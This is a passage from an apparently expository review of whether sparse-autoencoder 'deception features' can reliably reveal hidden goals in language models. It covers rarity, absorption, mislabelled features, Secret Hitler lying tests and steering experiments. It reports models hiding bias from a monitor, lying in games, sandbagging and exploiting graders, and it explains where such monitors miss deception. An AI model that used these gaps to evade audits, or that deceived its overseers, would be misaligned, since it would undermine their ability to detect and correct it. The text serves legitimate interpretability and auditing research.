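Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that interpretability or any other current approach will provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. He argues that superposition and errors in existing tools prevent very confident conclusions, even if models never try to disguise what happens inside them. He is responding to the common argument that developers must look inside a model because a deceptive AI could tell them whatever they wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda agrees that behaviour alone is weak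 evidence about such a system, but objects that people who make this argument don't hold interpretability to the same standard.

The absence of deception circuits is especially hard to establish. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a model, but to show that it has no such circuits, they would have to know that they hadn't missed any. Nanda asks whether understanding 90 per cent of the model would be enough for this, or 99, or 99.99.

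His claim is narrower than the title may suggest. By high reliability he means roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is not very confident in his forecast of what future research can achieve, and he declines to predict what large numbers of automated researchers might discover. The post therefore doesn't settle how much inactive features can show about present models, for which auditors may accept a lower standard of reliability.

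One reply to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* proposes that developers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part. In the olive oil example, this would mean replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output. Doing so would return the third number to 1 and remove the goal, even though no one had found it.

Other commenters doubt that this is feasible. One says that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models it addresses. Another warns that an SAE's output can carry information in the exact values of features, or in features that don't mean what researchers think. If a value of 1.07 instead of 1 for "praise for the user" encoded the recipe writer's preference for its brand, the goal would remain after the replacement under a harmless label.

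Another reply is that auditors don't need a complete inventory, because they need to know only whether a model's level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. This approach resembles Anthropic's comparisons between versions, and it works only if the share of deceptive episodes that the features miss stays roughly constant. Suppose an earlier and a later version both deceive in 10 per cent of episodes, but the features are active in 40 per cent of the earlier version's deceptive episodes and 20 per cent of the later version's. Auditors would see deception fall from 4 to 2 per cent of episodes, although the later version deceived just as often.

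### The shortage of agreed examples

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers currently lack the clear examples of deception needed to measure a detector's miss rate. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

A distinction adapted from the study of animals separates strategic deception from simpler kinds. A stick insect misleads predators merely by its shape. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but does so by instinct. A poker player deceives strategically, because he bluffs to make an opponent believe something and would play differently against someone with different beliefs. To tell whether a model is deceiving strategically or following a learned reflex, researchers have to change what the other party appears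 to believe and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to assess loan applications. One copy of the model summarised each application, and another read the summary and made the decision. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which the monitor didn't catch.

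The model may have planned to conceal its bias, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing more harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the task was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation. If it was a reflex, deception features might correctly be inactive throughout. An auditor who was reassured by this would overlook an undisclosed preference that the monitor had not detected.

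Role-play causes a different problem. MASK, a test of honesty in language models, includes a scenario in which the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security incident at the facility he guards. The President asks him whether the documents there are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. MASK would label this dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to mislead anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would be likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications.

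The miss rate can depend heavily on which transcripts are labelled deceptive. Suppose researchers label 100 transcripts deceptive, and the deception features are active in 60 and inactive in 40, for a miss rate of 40 per cent. If 30 of the inactive cases are really harmless role-play, only 10 of the remaining 70 transcripts are misses, or 14 per cent. If 50 of the active cases are role-play instead, 40 of the remaining 50 are misses, or 80 per cent. Depending on the labels, the same feature readings could make inactivity look quite informative or almost worthless as evidence.

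A model may also believe something false because of its prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. After the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself. In that case its false statements were not lies, and inactive deception features would be the correct result.

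Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems. One is to look for statements the model knows to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. An auditor could question the model after each episode and check its answers for such statements. This might help with the recipe writer, which might have to lie if asked why it recommended the brand. However, auditors would still have to establish what the model believed.

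Researchers could also take labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models when the reasoning states an intention to deceive. But if researchers label every other transcript honest, they mislabel any deception that the reasoning doesn't state. A detector that passed such a test might respond only to words about deceiving, and so add little to what researchers could learn by reading the text.

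Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how much findings from a model's text can differ from findings from its activations. In about 0.1 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, the model speculated in its written reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the intended task. In about 0.5 per cent of sampled episodes, the AV's descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was adapting its behaviour to exploit a grader. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the second depended on how researchers prompted the AV and included cases that Anthropic considers benign.

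If the AV was right, someone reading only the text would have missed most of these episodes. If it was wrong, the tool meant to catch what the text leaves out is unreliable. The card reports no indicators that the model pursued coherent dangerous goals across contexts, and either possibility is a reason to be cautious about that result.

### The value of an imperfect layer

Neither Nanda nor his co-authors conclude that developers should give up on such tools. Smith and colleagues write that a deception detector "with any signal at all" could reduce risk during testing or deployment. Nanda recommends combining several imperfect defences. In his view, interpretability adds evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods, and it makes deception riskier for the model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that by December 2025 Nanda's team had turned from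 trying to understand models completely to work that it could test on current models and connect to concrete safety goals.

Even a weak detector can be useful over many episodes. Suppose deception features are active in only 20 per cent of deceptive episodes. If the model deceives in 20 episodes and the detector's misses are independent, the detector has about a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one.

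A long run of inactive readings is much more reassuring than a single one only if the detector's misses are independent. If the dictionary has no feature for this kind of deception, the detector will miss it in the twentieth episode for the same reason as in the first. Similarly, Anthropic relied heavily on its earlier model Opus 4.7 to review transcripts and score behaviour in its assessment of Opus 4.8, and two models from the same family may share blind spots.

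### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement comes from asking for different conclusions. Olah wants to support a claim about all of a model's behaviour, Nanda doubts that anyone can provide near-certainty about superintelligent systems, and Anthropic's reports use inactivity to adjust a probability. But how large that adjustment should be depends on five questions of fact:

1. Does the dictionary contain a feature for what the model is hiding? Anthropic relies on dictionaries that it knows to be incomplete, while the argument for a complete inventory allows no gaps at all.
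2. Do the labels describe what the features represent, and have auditors chosen the right ones to watch? A complete list with misleading labels could still hide a deception feature.
3. Can a model act on a hidden goal while every deception feature is inactive? Anthropic's inferences assume that concealment usually leaves some trace in the watched features. The loan model may be a counterexample, if it learned a reflex.
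4. Would the tested inputs bring the goal out? Anthropic is fairly confident of this for broad goals, while Nanda points out that models can already tell when someone is evaluating them.
5. How often do the features stay inactive when a model is known to have a hidden goal? Anthropic's safety case sketch would use model organisms to find out. Smith and colleagues consider them promising but expect much the same uncertainty about the models' beliefs and motives.

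## Whether the dictionary contains the relevant feature

A model can know and use a concept that has no feature in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, could list all of London's boroughs when asked and could name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the model, and in the largest they found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

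In 2024, researchers suggested that larger dictionaries might supply the missing features. Later work has found that enlarging the dictionary leaves some gaps unfilled and makes others worse.

### Rare concepts and dead features

All three dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations at the model's middle layer, leaving up to 35 per cent in the reconstruction error. Many of their features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

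| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one, but only a little over four times as many live features. The test for dead features can't distinguish useless features from those that activate very rarely. A feature that responds to one token in 100 million has about a 90 per cent chance of staying inactive throughout the test's sample.

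To find out which concepts get a feature, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They counted how often each name occurred in text like that used to train the SAEs. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

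The training objective explains why frequency matters so much. Suppose a concept adds a component of size a to the activations on a share p of tokens, in a direction that no other feature covers. Without a feature for it, the squared error on those tokens includes a². With a feature of value f, the cost is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = a − λ/2. If a is larger than λ/2, the feature therefore lowers the average training loss by

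p × (a − λ/2)²

This quantity depends only on how common and how strong the concept is. If λ is 2, the quantity is 0.0001 for a punctuation pattern of strength 2 that occurs on one token in 10,000. It is 0.0000081, about a twelfth as much, for a hidden aim of strength 10 that occurs on one token in 10 million, so an SAE with room for only one of them would learn the punctuation pattern.

The calculation also shows that the penalty lowers every value by λ/2. A component smaller than that gets a value of exactly zero, even if the dictionary has a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues call the general problem shrinkage and believe it significantly harmed their SAEs.

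### How rare is deceiving one's developers?

Deception in general is common in text. Templeton and colleagues note that varied training text includes countless stories of betrayal and killer robots, and even their smallest dictionary had features for secrecy and for honesty. When the researchers held the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. Without steering, Claude claimed to "forget" a word when a user asked it to, although it cannot do this. Raising the honesty feature made it answer accurately.

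Deceiving one's own developers is a much narrower concept. It probably appears in ordinary text mainly in science fiction and writing about AI safety. The training text for these SAEs also included no conversations in the format people use to talk to Claude, where a real case would be likely to occur. A particular hidden aim is narrower still. A dictionary may well have a feature for olive oil, but few documents describe an assistant that secretly favours one brand of it.

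A dictionary can represent a concept through a combination of features even if it has no single feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, features for secrecy and for AI companies might together represent deceiving one's developers, and an auditor watching the secrecy feature could then notice a sign of this. But these features would not help the auditor detect a goal that, like the recipe writer's, needs no deception.

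An auditor can therefore reasonably expect a large dictionary to contain some feature for deception, but not one for the particular goal. Testing more episodes can't make up for a missing feature. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the dictionary lacks the relevant feature, and that if it has one, the feature is active in 90 per cent of deceptive episodes. The chance that the auditor sees no activation of the relevant feature is then 37 per cent after one deceptive episode (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1). With more deceptive episodes, it falls towards 30 per cent, the chance that the feature is missing.

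### Splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If a deception feature split this way, an auditor might find the feature for financial fraud and overlook the ones for flattery or false reports of finished work.

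Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and represent a blue square with two of them. An SAE with nine features can learn one for each combination and represent a blue square with only one, which the sparsity penalty rewards. It would then have a feature for blue squares but none for blue.

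To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature SAE for the small language model GPT-2. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included science, fame and Germany. Such parts explained about 55 per cent of the variance in the feature directions. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, another language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

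Auditors can manage feature splitting if they find all the pieces, for example with contrastive pairs, and monitor them together. This works less well when the general feature still exists and appears intact.

### Absorption

Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first produced it in a toy setting with four known features. When the four occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0. The SAE still learned a feature with exactly the direction of feature 0, but it was inactive whenever feature 1 was present. The SAE's feature for feature 1 had a direction that combined the two.

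Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without adding any error. Suppose the two original features have perpendicular directions and each has size 1. The penalty for representing them separately is 2λ. A single feature that points along their sum has a value of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ.

Chanin and colleagues then found absorption in Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the task of naming a word's first letter. One feature appeared to represent "starts with S" and was active on most words that do. It was inactive on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction.

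The researchers checked which feature the model relied on. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When they repeated the test with the "starts with S" component removed from that feature, the effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" concept while the feature labelled with that concept was at zero. An auditor who checked only the labelled feature would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't using the concept, and the feature's most active examples would not have revealed the problem.

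Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. They say such gaps would matter for detecting deceptive behaviour, but they tested only spelling, so the rate for deception features is unknown.

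Absorption and rarity affect different kinds of deception. A narrower concept can absorb part of a general deception feature only if it is common enough to have its own feature. Misleading a grader about test results might be common enough if the dictionary was trained on coding sessions. A very rare kind of deception would have no feature of its own, so the general feature might still activate on it. A larger dictionary has features for rarer kinds of deception, but each of these could stop the general feature from activating on the same cases. Auditors who watch only the general feature could therefore miss more cases with a larger dictionary than with a smaller one.

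### Dictionaries that differ by chance

The random weights an SAE starts from influence which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, and counted the pair as shared if both their encoder templates and their decoder directions were closely aligned. For Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42 per cent of about 33,000 SAE features were shared. For Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of about 131,000 were shared.

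Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42 per cent chance of a match in each of the others, only about 1 per cent would have had none. Some features therefore appear in almost every SAE and others in hardly any. Features that were seldom active tended to have no match, which suggests that an SAE may miss rare concepts.

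Many unmatched features were hard to interpret, so some may be accidents of training whose loss matters little. But a significant number had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE represented something unrelated. The second SAE may still have represented such citations with a combination of other features, so a missing match doesn't prove that the information was lost. But whether the dictionary has a single feature for a particular kind of deception may depend partly on luck, which matters to an auditor who watches individual features.

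Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs that use ReLU and the older sparsity penalty than between TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had reported over 90 per cent overlap for smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. More data may not be enough to make SAEs learn the same features, judging by the title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility* (2026).

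### Structure in the reconstruction error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the error is predictable. Auditors therefore can't safely ignore it as noise. The researchers looked for a fixed matrix that would reproduce an SAE's error when multiplied by the model's activations. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the best matrices explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error. The researchers take this as a sign that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. The error in the olive oil example was entirely predictable in this way, because it always equalled the third number minus its offset of 1.

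The rest of the error, which no matrix predicts, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. It also seems to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could learn. When the researchers trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the SAE for the unpredictable part left 59 per cent unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the predictable part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret.

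Engels and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's output, which made the model worse at predicting text. Adding back either part of the SAE's error repaired the damage roughly in proportion to that part's size. They also found that larger SAEs do badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If a hidden goal affects the activations mainly on such tokens, training a somewhat larger SAE may not reveal it.

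These experiments don't show whether the error contains anything relevant to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) came closer to testing that in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, and compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property directly from the activations. They trained on some methods of disguising harmful requests and tested on others.

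The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A classifier that used only the best single SAE feature couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new disguises. A linear probe that used the SAE's output instead of the original activations also did distinctly worse on them. The SAE had apparently discarded information about harmful intent that was present in the model.

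Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or that the model may not represent it as a single concept. In the second case, the SAE worked as intended and the probe relied on a mixture of many concepts. Either way, an auditor who looked for one "harmful intent" feature would often have found it inactive when a request was harmful. However, the experiment concerned the user's intentions, and a model may represent its own intentions differently.

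The team responded by giving SAE research lower priority. They still consider SAEs useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and used them to find formatting quirks in their own data that a classifier could have mistaken for signs of harm. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods found such quirks about as well as SAEs did.

### One layer and one version

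A dictionary covers only the part of the model whose activations it was trained on. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They also suspected that large models spread many features over several layers. The activations they studied accumulate the output of all earlier layers, which helps to recover such features, but they lack anything that later layers add. The researchers thought it quite likely that even this one layer contains orders of magnitude more features than they found. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training the model did.

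A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE trained on several layers, or on two models, at once. A multi-layer crosscoder can represent a concept as one feature even when the model spreads that concept across layers. But crosscoders still rely on a sparsity penalty and a limited number of features, so there is no clear reason to expect them to solve the problems of rarity and absorption. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues include crosscoders among the methods they doubt will transform the field soon.

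Later training of the model can also leave a dictionary out of date. If the model acquires a hidden goal during reinforcement learning, an SAE trained beforehand could not have learned a feature for that goal. Its reconstruction error might stay low, because a goal that affects few tokens adds little to the average. Stable error between versions, which Anthropic checked for Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows that an SAE still works in general, but not that it covers everything new.

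### Larger or more targeted dictionaries

Larger dictionaries add coverage. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features and found that 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these features responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where that feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's. Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally reduced its error, which shows that they carried new information.

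But larger SAEs also show more splitting and absorption and less agreement between training runs, and the unpredictable part of their error hardly changes. Leask and colleagues, who did not study very large SAEs, conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic features, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the features in synthetic data, where researchers know the full list.

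Changing the training objective may help more than adding features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues regard Matryoshka SAEs as a promising step against absorption. These SAEs have nested groups of features, from small to large, and each group must reconstruct the activations on its own. This favors general features that stay active even when more specific ones are available.

Researchers can also train the SAE on text in which the concept is more common. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, they could choose documents in which it occurs once in 10 million. According to the frequency rule, a dictionary with 12 million live features could then contain it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts. In the harmful-intent experiment, training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the prompts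 used to train the probes made no significant difference, so more relevant text does not guarantee a more useful feature.

Auditors can choose such text only if they know roughly what to look for, so they can collect examples of deception but not of a goal that nobody has thought of. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, avoid this problem by comparing a model with others. They train one dictionary on four reference models and use its features to reconstruct a fifth model's activations as well as possible. They then train a second dictionary only on the part that the first fails to reconstruct, so that its features aren't used up on common concepts the first already covers.

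They tested this by planting three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, in versions of the open models Mistral and Qwen. The shared dictionary left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained in Mistral and 73 per cent in Qwen, so there was much left for the second dictionary to capture. Its top-ranked feature matched the planted objective in all six runs. On Mistral, the researchers also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder for comparison, and neither ranked the planted objective first.

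This is the most direct evidence so far that a different training method can reveal a hidden goal that a standard dictionary misses or makes hard to find. The method depends on the reference models lacking the goal, so like a comparison between two versions of one model, it could miss a goal that all the models share.

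## Whether the labels pick out the right features

Even when a dictionary contains a feature for what a model is hiding, auditors have to find it among thousands or millions of others. They often search the labels for words such as "deception". If a label is wrong, or the feature is narrower than its label suggests, the auditors may watch a feature that stays inactive while the model deceives.

### How features get their labels

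*Group-SAE* (2024), which proposes a way to train SAEs with less compute, describes a typical procedure for labelling features with language models. The researchers run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they give a language model called the explainer 10 short passages that activate the feature and 10 random ones. The explainer describes what the feature responds to, and this description becomes the label.

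A language model called the scorer then tests the label. In detection scoring, it reads the label and some new passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether particular tokens in a passage activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values.

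A label can do well on one test and badly on another. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer marked the highlighted tokens as fitting the label, but didn't classify the passages as a whole as activating the feature. Another feature's label scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation.

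### Precision and recall

Precision measures how specific a label is, as the share of texts activating the feature that contain the labelled concept. Recall measures how sensitive it is, as the share of texts containing the concept that activate the feature.

Suppose auditors have 10,000 texts, of which 200 are deceptive, and a feature labelled "deception" behaves as follows:

| | Deceptive texts | Honest texts | Total |
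|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Feature inactive | 155 | 9,795 | 9,950 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The precision is 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. The recall is 45 out of 200, or 22.5 per cent, so the miss rate is 77.5 per cent. The auditors should raise the probability that a text is deceptive from 2 per cent to 90 per cent if the feature is active, but lower it only to about 1.6 per cent if the feature is inactive. The argument from inactivity depends on recall, so this feature's high precision does not support it.

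A standard test would still give the label an excellent score. Suppose the scorer receives 10 texts that activate the feature and 10 that don't, recognises deception perfectly, and predicts that the feature is active on every deceptive text. On average it will be right about 9 of the 10 active texts and, because deception is rare among the inactive ones, 9.8 of those 10, so its accuracy will be 94 per cent. With the same precision and perfect recall, the accuracy would be 95 per cent, so the test barely registers that the feature misses most deception.

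To see the difference, the auditors would have to choose texts because they are deceptive, regardless of whether the feature is active on them. This feature would be active on four or five out of 20 such texts.

Sampling texts poorly can make an otherwise good measure unreliable. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares 17 measures by how well they identify the right label when researchers already know it. For two sizes of GPT-2, correlation ranked first when calculated over all the data, but fifteenth when calculated on only top-activating and random examples.

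### High scores with low recall

Evidence of this problem predates most SAE research. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examines 300 of the highest-scoring labels that GPT-4 wrote for individual neurons, which are single units of a model rather than SAE features. The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. GPT-4's scores did not predict which of these labels were better, as their correlation with a combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1.

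In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated the recall of SAE features without relying on labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write 10 more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature.

Most features from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages written by the language model, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83 per cent of real examples.

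About 6 per cent of the high-scoring features therefore missed at least half of the passages. But the test excluded nearly 80 per cent of the features that Tian and colleagues had sampled, because they were too rare or because short excerpts often failed to activate them. A feature for deceiving the model's developers could easily be among the excluded features.

The new passages also closely resembled the original examples. If all the examples for a "deception" feature concern unfaithful husbands, the new passages will too, and the feature could pass this test while missing every lie about software. An auditor who relies on the label "deception" needs the feature to activate on every kind of deception. A wider SAE is unlikely to help, since average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider.

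### Deception features in a game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, examined whether features with deception labels are active when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret teams. The model receives a transcript of five invented rounds and the start of a sixth. It plays the Fascist Leader, and its team wins immediately if the other players elect it president.

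Two players ask the model directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. Lying in speeches is against the rules, but nobody enforces them, and the incoming president can pardon any offence. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and to care only about winning. The model can admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal.

All 38 models the researchers tested lied at least once. When the researchers renamed the teams Snails and Slugs to remove the politics, all six models they tried lied at least once. But models didn't lie every time. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 games, and in a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet openly declared itself a Liar.

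The researchers then studied lies using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They searched the automatic feature labels for words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood", and checked the matching features.

| Feature | Label | Activity during the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | inactive in most |
| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | inactive in most |
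| 6442 | deception and manipulation | inactive in most |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | inactive in most |
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | reliably active |

Feature 1741 is the most striking case, because a candidate who lies about his party in an election speech fits its label almost exactly. One possible explanation is that the label came from articles about politicians' lies, and that the feature responds to such articles rather than to lying. In an appendix, features 14971, 1741 and 5665 are called "consistently flagged", but it is unclear whether this refers to their activity or to the label search.

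The secrecy feature would have alerted an auditor who was watching it. But the game is full of talk about hidden roles and secret loyalties, so the feature may have responded to the setting rather than the lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how active it was when a model told the truth.

They rightly call their findings preliminary. They ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, had no budget for computing, and lost some records when an online service closed. They also don't say how many lies activated each feature, so readers can't calculate a miss rate from "most".

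The role also makes lying part of the game, so the problem with role-play that Smith and colleagues described applies here. If the model was only playing a character, the experiment provides more evidence about lying in games than about hidden goals.

A further experiment suggests that features with unexpected labels can carry useful information. The researchers gave Llama 70B 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. Average feature activity differed clearly between the cases where it traded and those where it refused. The features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data", which a search for labels about deception would not find. However, the prompts varied in wording, so some of these features may have tracked the wording rather than the model's decision.

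### Conflicting results from steering

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B, using an SAE from the company Goodfire. They steered over 100 features whose labels concerned deception, identity or concealment, on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1. Fully suppressing a deception feature never made the model honest. The model still claimed to be a Snail when "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to either end of the scale. By contrast, steering a feature for bananas could stop the model from mentioning them.

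The comparison with bananas is a little unfair as a test of the deception features, because a model can be stopped from mentioning bananas by making a few words less likely. That would not stop a model from lying with the words "I am a Snail", since an honest Snail would say the same thing.

In one exception, suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but left the model's text badly incoherent. In another, turning up a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced confessions in the style of a public apology. If that effect is reliable, a feature with a grammar label affected honesty more than most features with deception labels.

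*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) reports a different result from the same model with features from the same company, including one with the same label about tactical deception. The paper is mainly about models' claims to be conscious, but it also uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Berg and colleagues steered small groups of features with labels for deception and role-play. The model answered truthfully 44 per cent of the time with the features suppressed and 20 per cent with them amplified. Its answers were more truthful under suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

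Berg and colleagues report no score for the model without steering, so suppression may have made it more truthful than usual, or amplification may just have made it worse at answering questions. The language model that judged the answers could only choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", so an honest mistake counted as deception.

A test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on the same model gave ambiguous results. Instructions to underperform reduced its accuracy on 1,000 questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Researchers steered 15 features, including one labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". Steering some features related to sandbagging or to being tested restored part of the lost accuracy, but so did steering a feature for Japanese emoticons. Steering may simply have disrupted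 the effect of the instruction, as random noise can.

Differences in method could explain much of the conflict. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran a small number of games and checked whether the lying stopped, while Berg and colleagues compared averages over hundreds of questions. If suppressing a feature reduced the probability of lying in each game from 100 to 80 per cent, the model would still lie in all five games of a five-game test about a third of the time. Berg and colleagues also steered several features at once. If a model's representation of deception is spread over many features, suppressing one may do little, which would fit the occasional success of suppressing three.

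The two tasks may also involve different behaviors, since a model can repeat a misconception without intending to mislead anyone. Features labeled as deceptive might affect how readily a model says something false or takes on a persona, but have little effect on whether it lies in a game that rewards lying. Researchers could test these explanations by running both tasks with the same features and settings, and comparing the results with unsteered runs and runs that steer random features.

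Even a clear steering result wouldn't establish recall, the share of lies during which a feature is active. A feature could be active during every lie without causing any of them, and it would then be a good lie detector despite failing every steering test. The Gemma Scope readings are more relevant to the argument from inactivity, so their lack of counts is a serious gap.

### Features that follow words

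A feature may get the label "deception" because it responds to words that often accompany deception. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe simple errors of this kind in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. One feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". Another feature, whose label was about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on exposure in photography.

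Such features lack precision and would cause false alarms. But another coffee feature, which Ronge and colleagues chose as a well-behaved example, also had gaps in its recall. It was active on "coffee", "espresso" and coffee terms in German and Japanese, but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema" in the same passage. Ronge and colleagues picked a few examples to urge caution and don't estimate how common these errors are.

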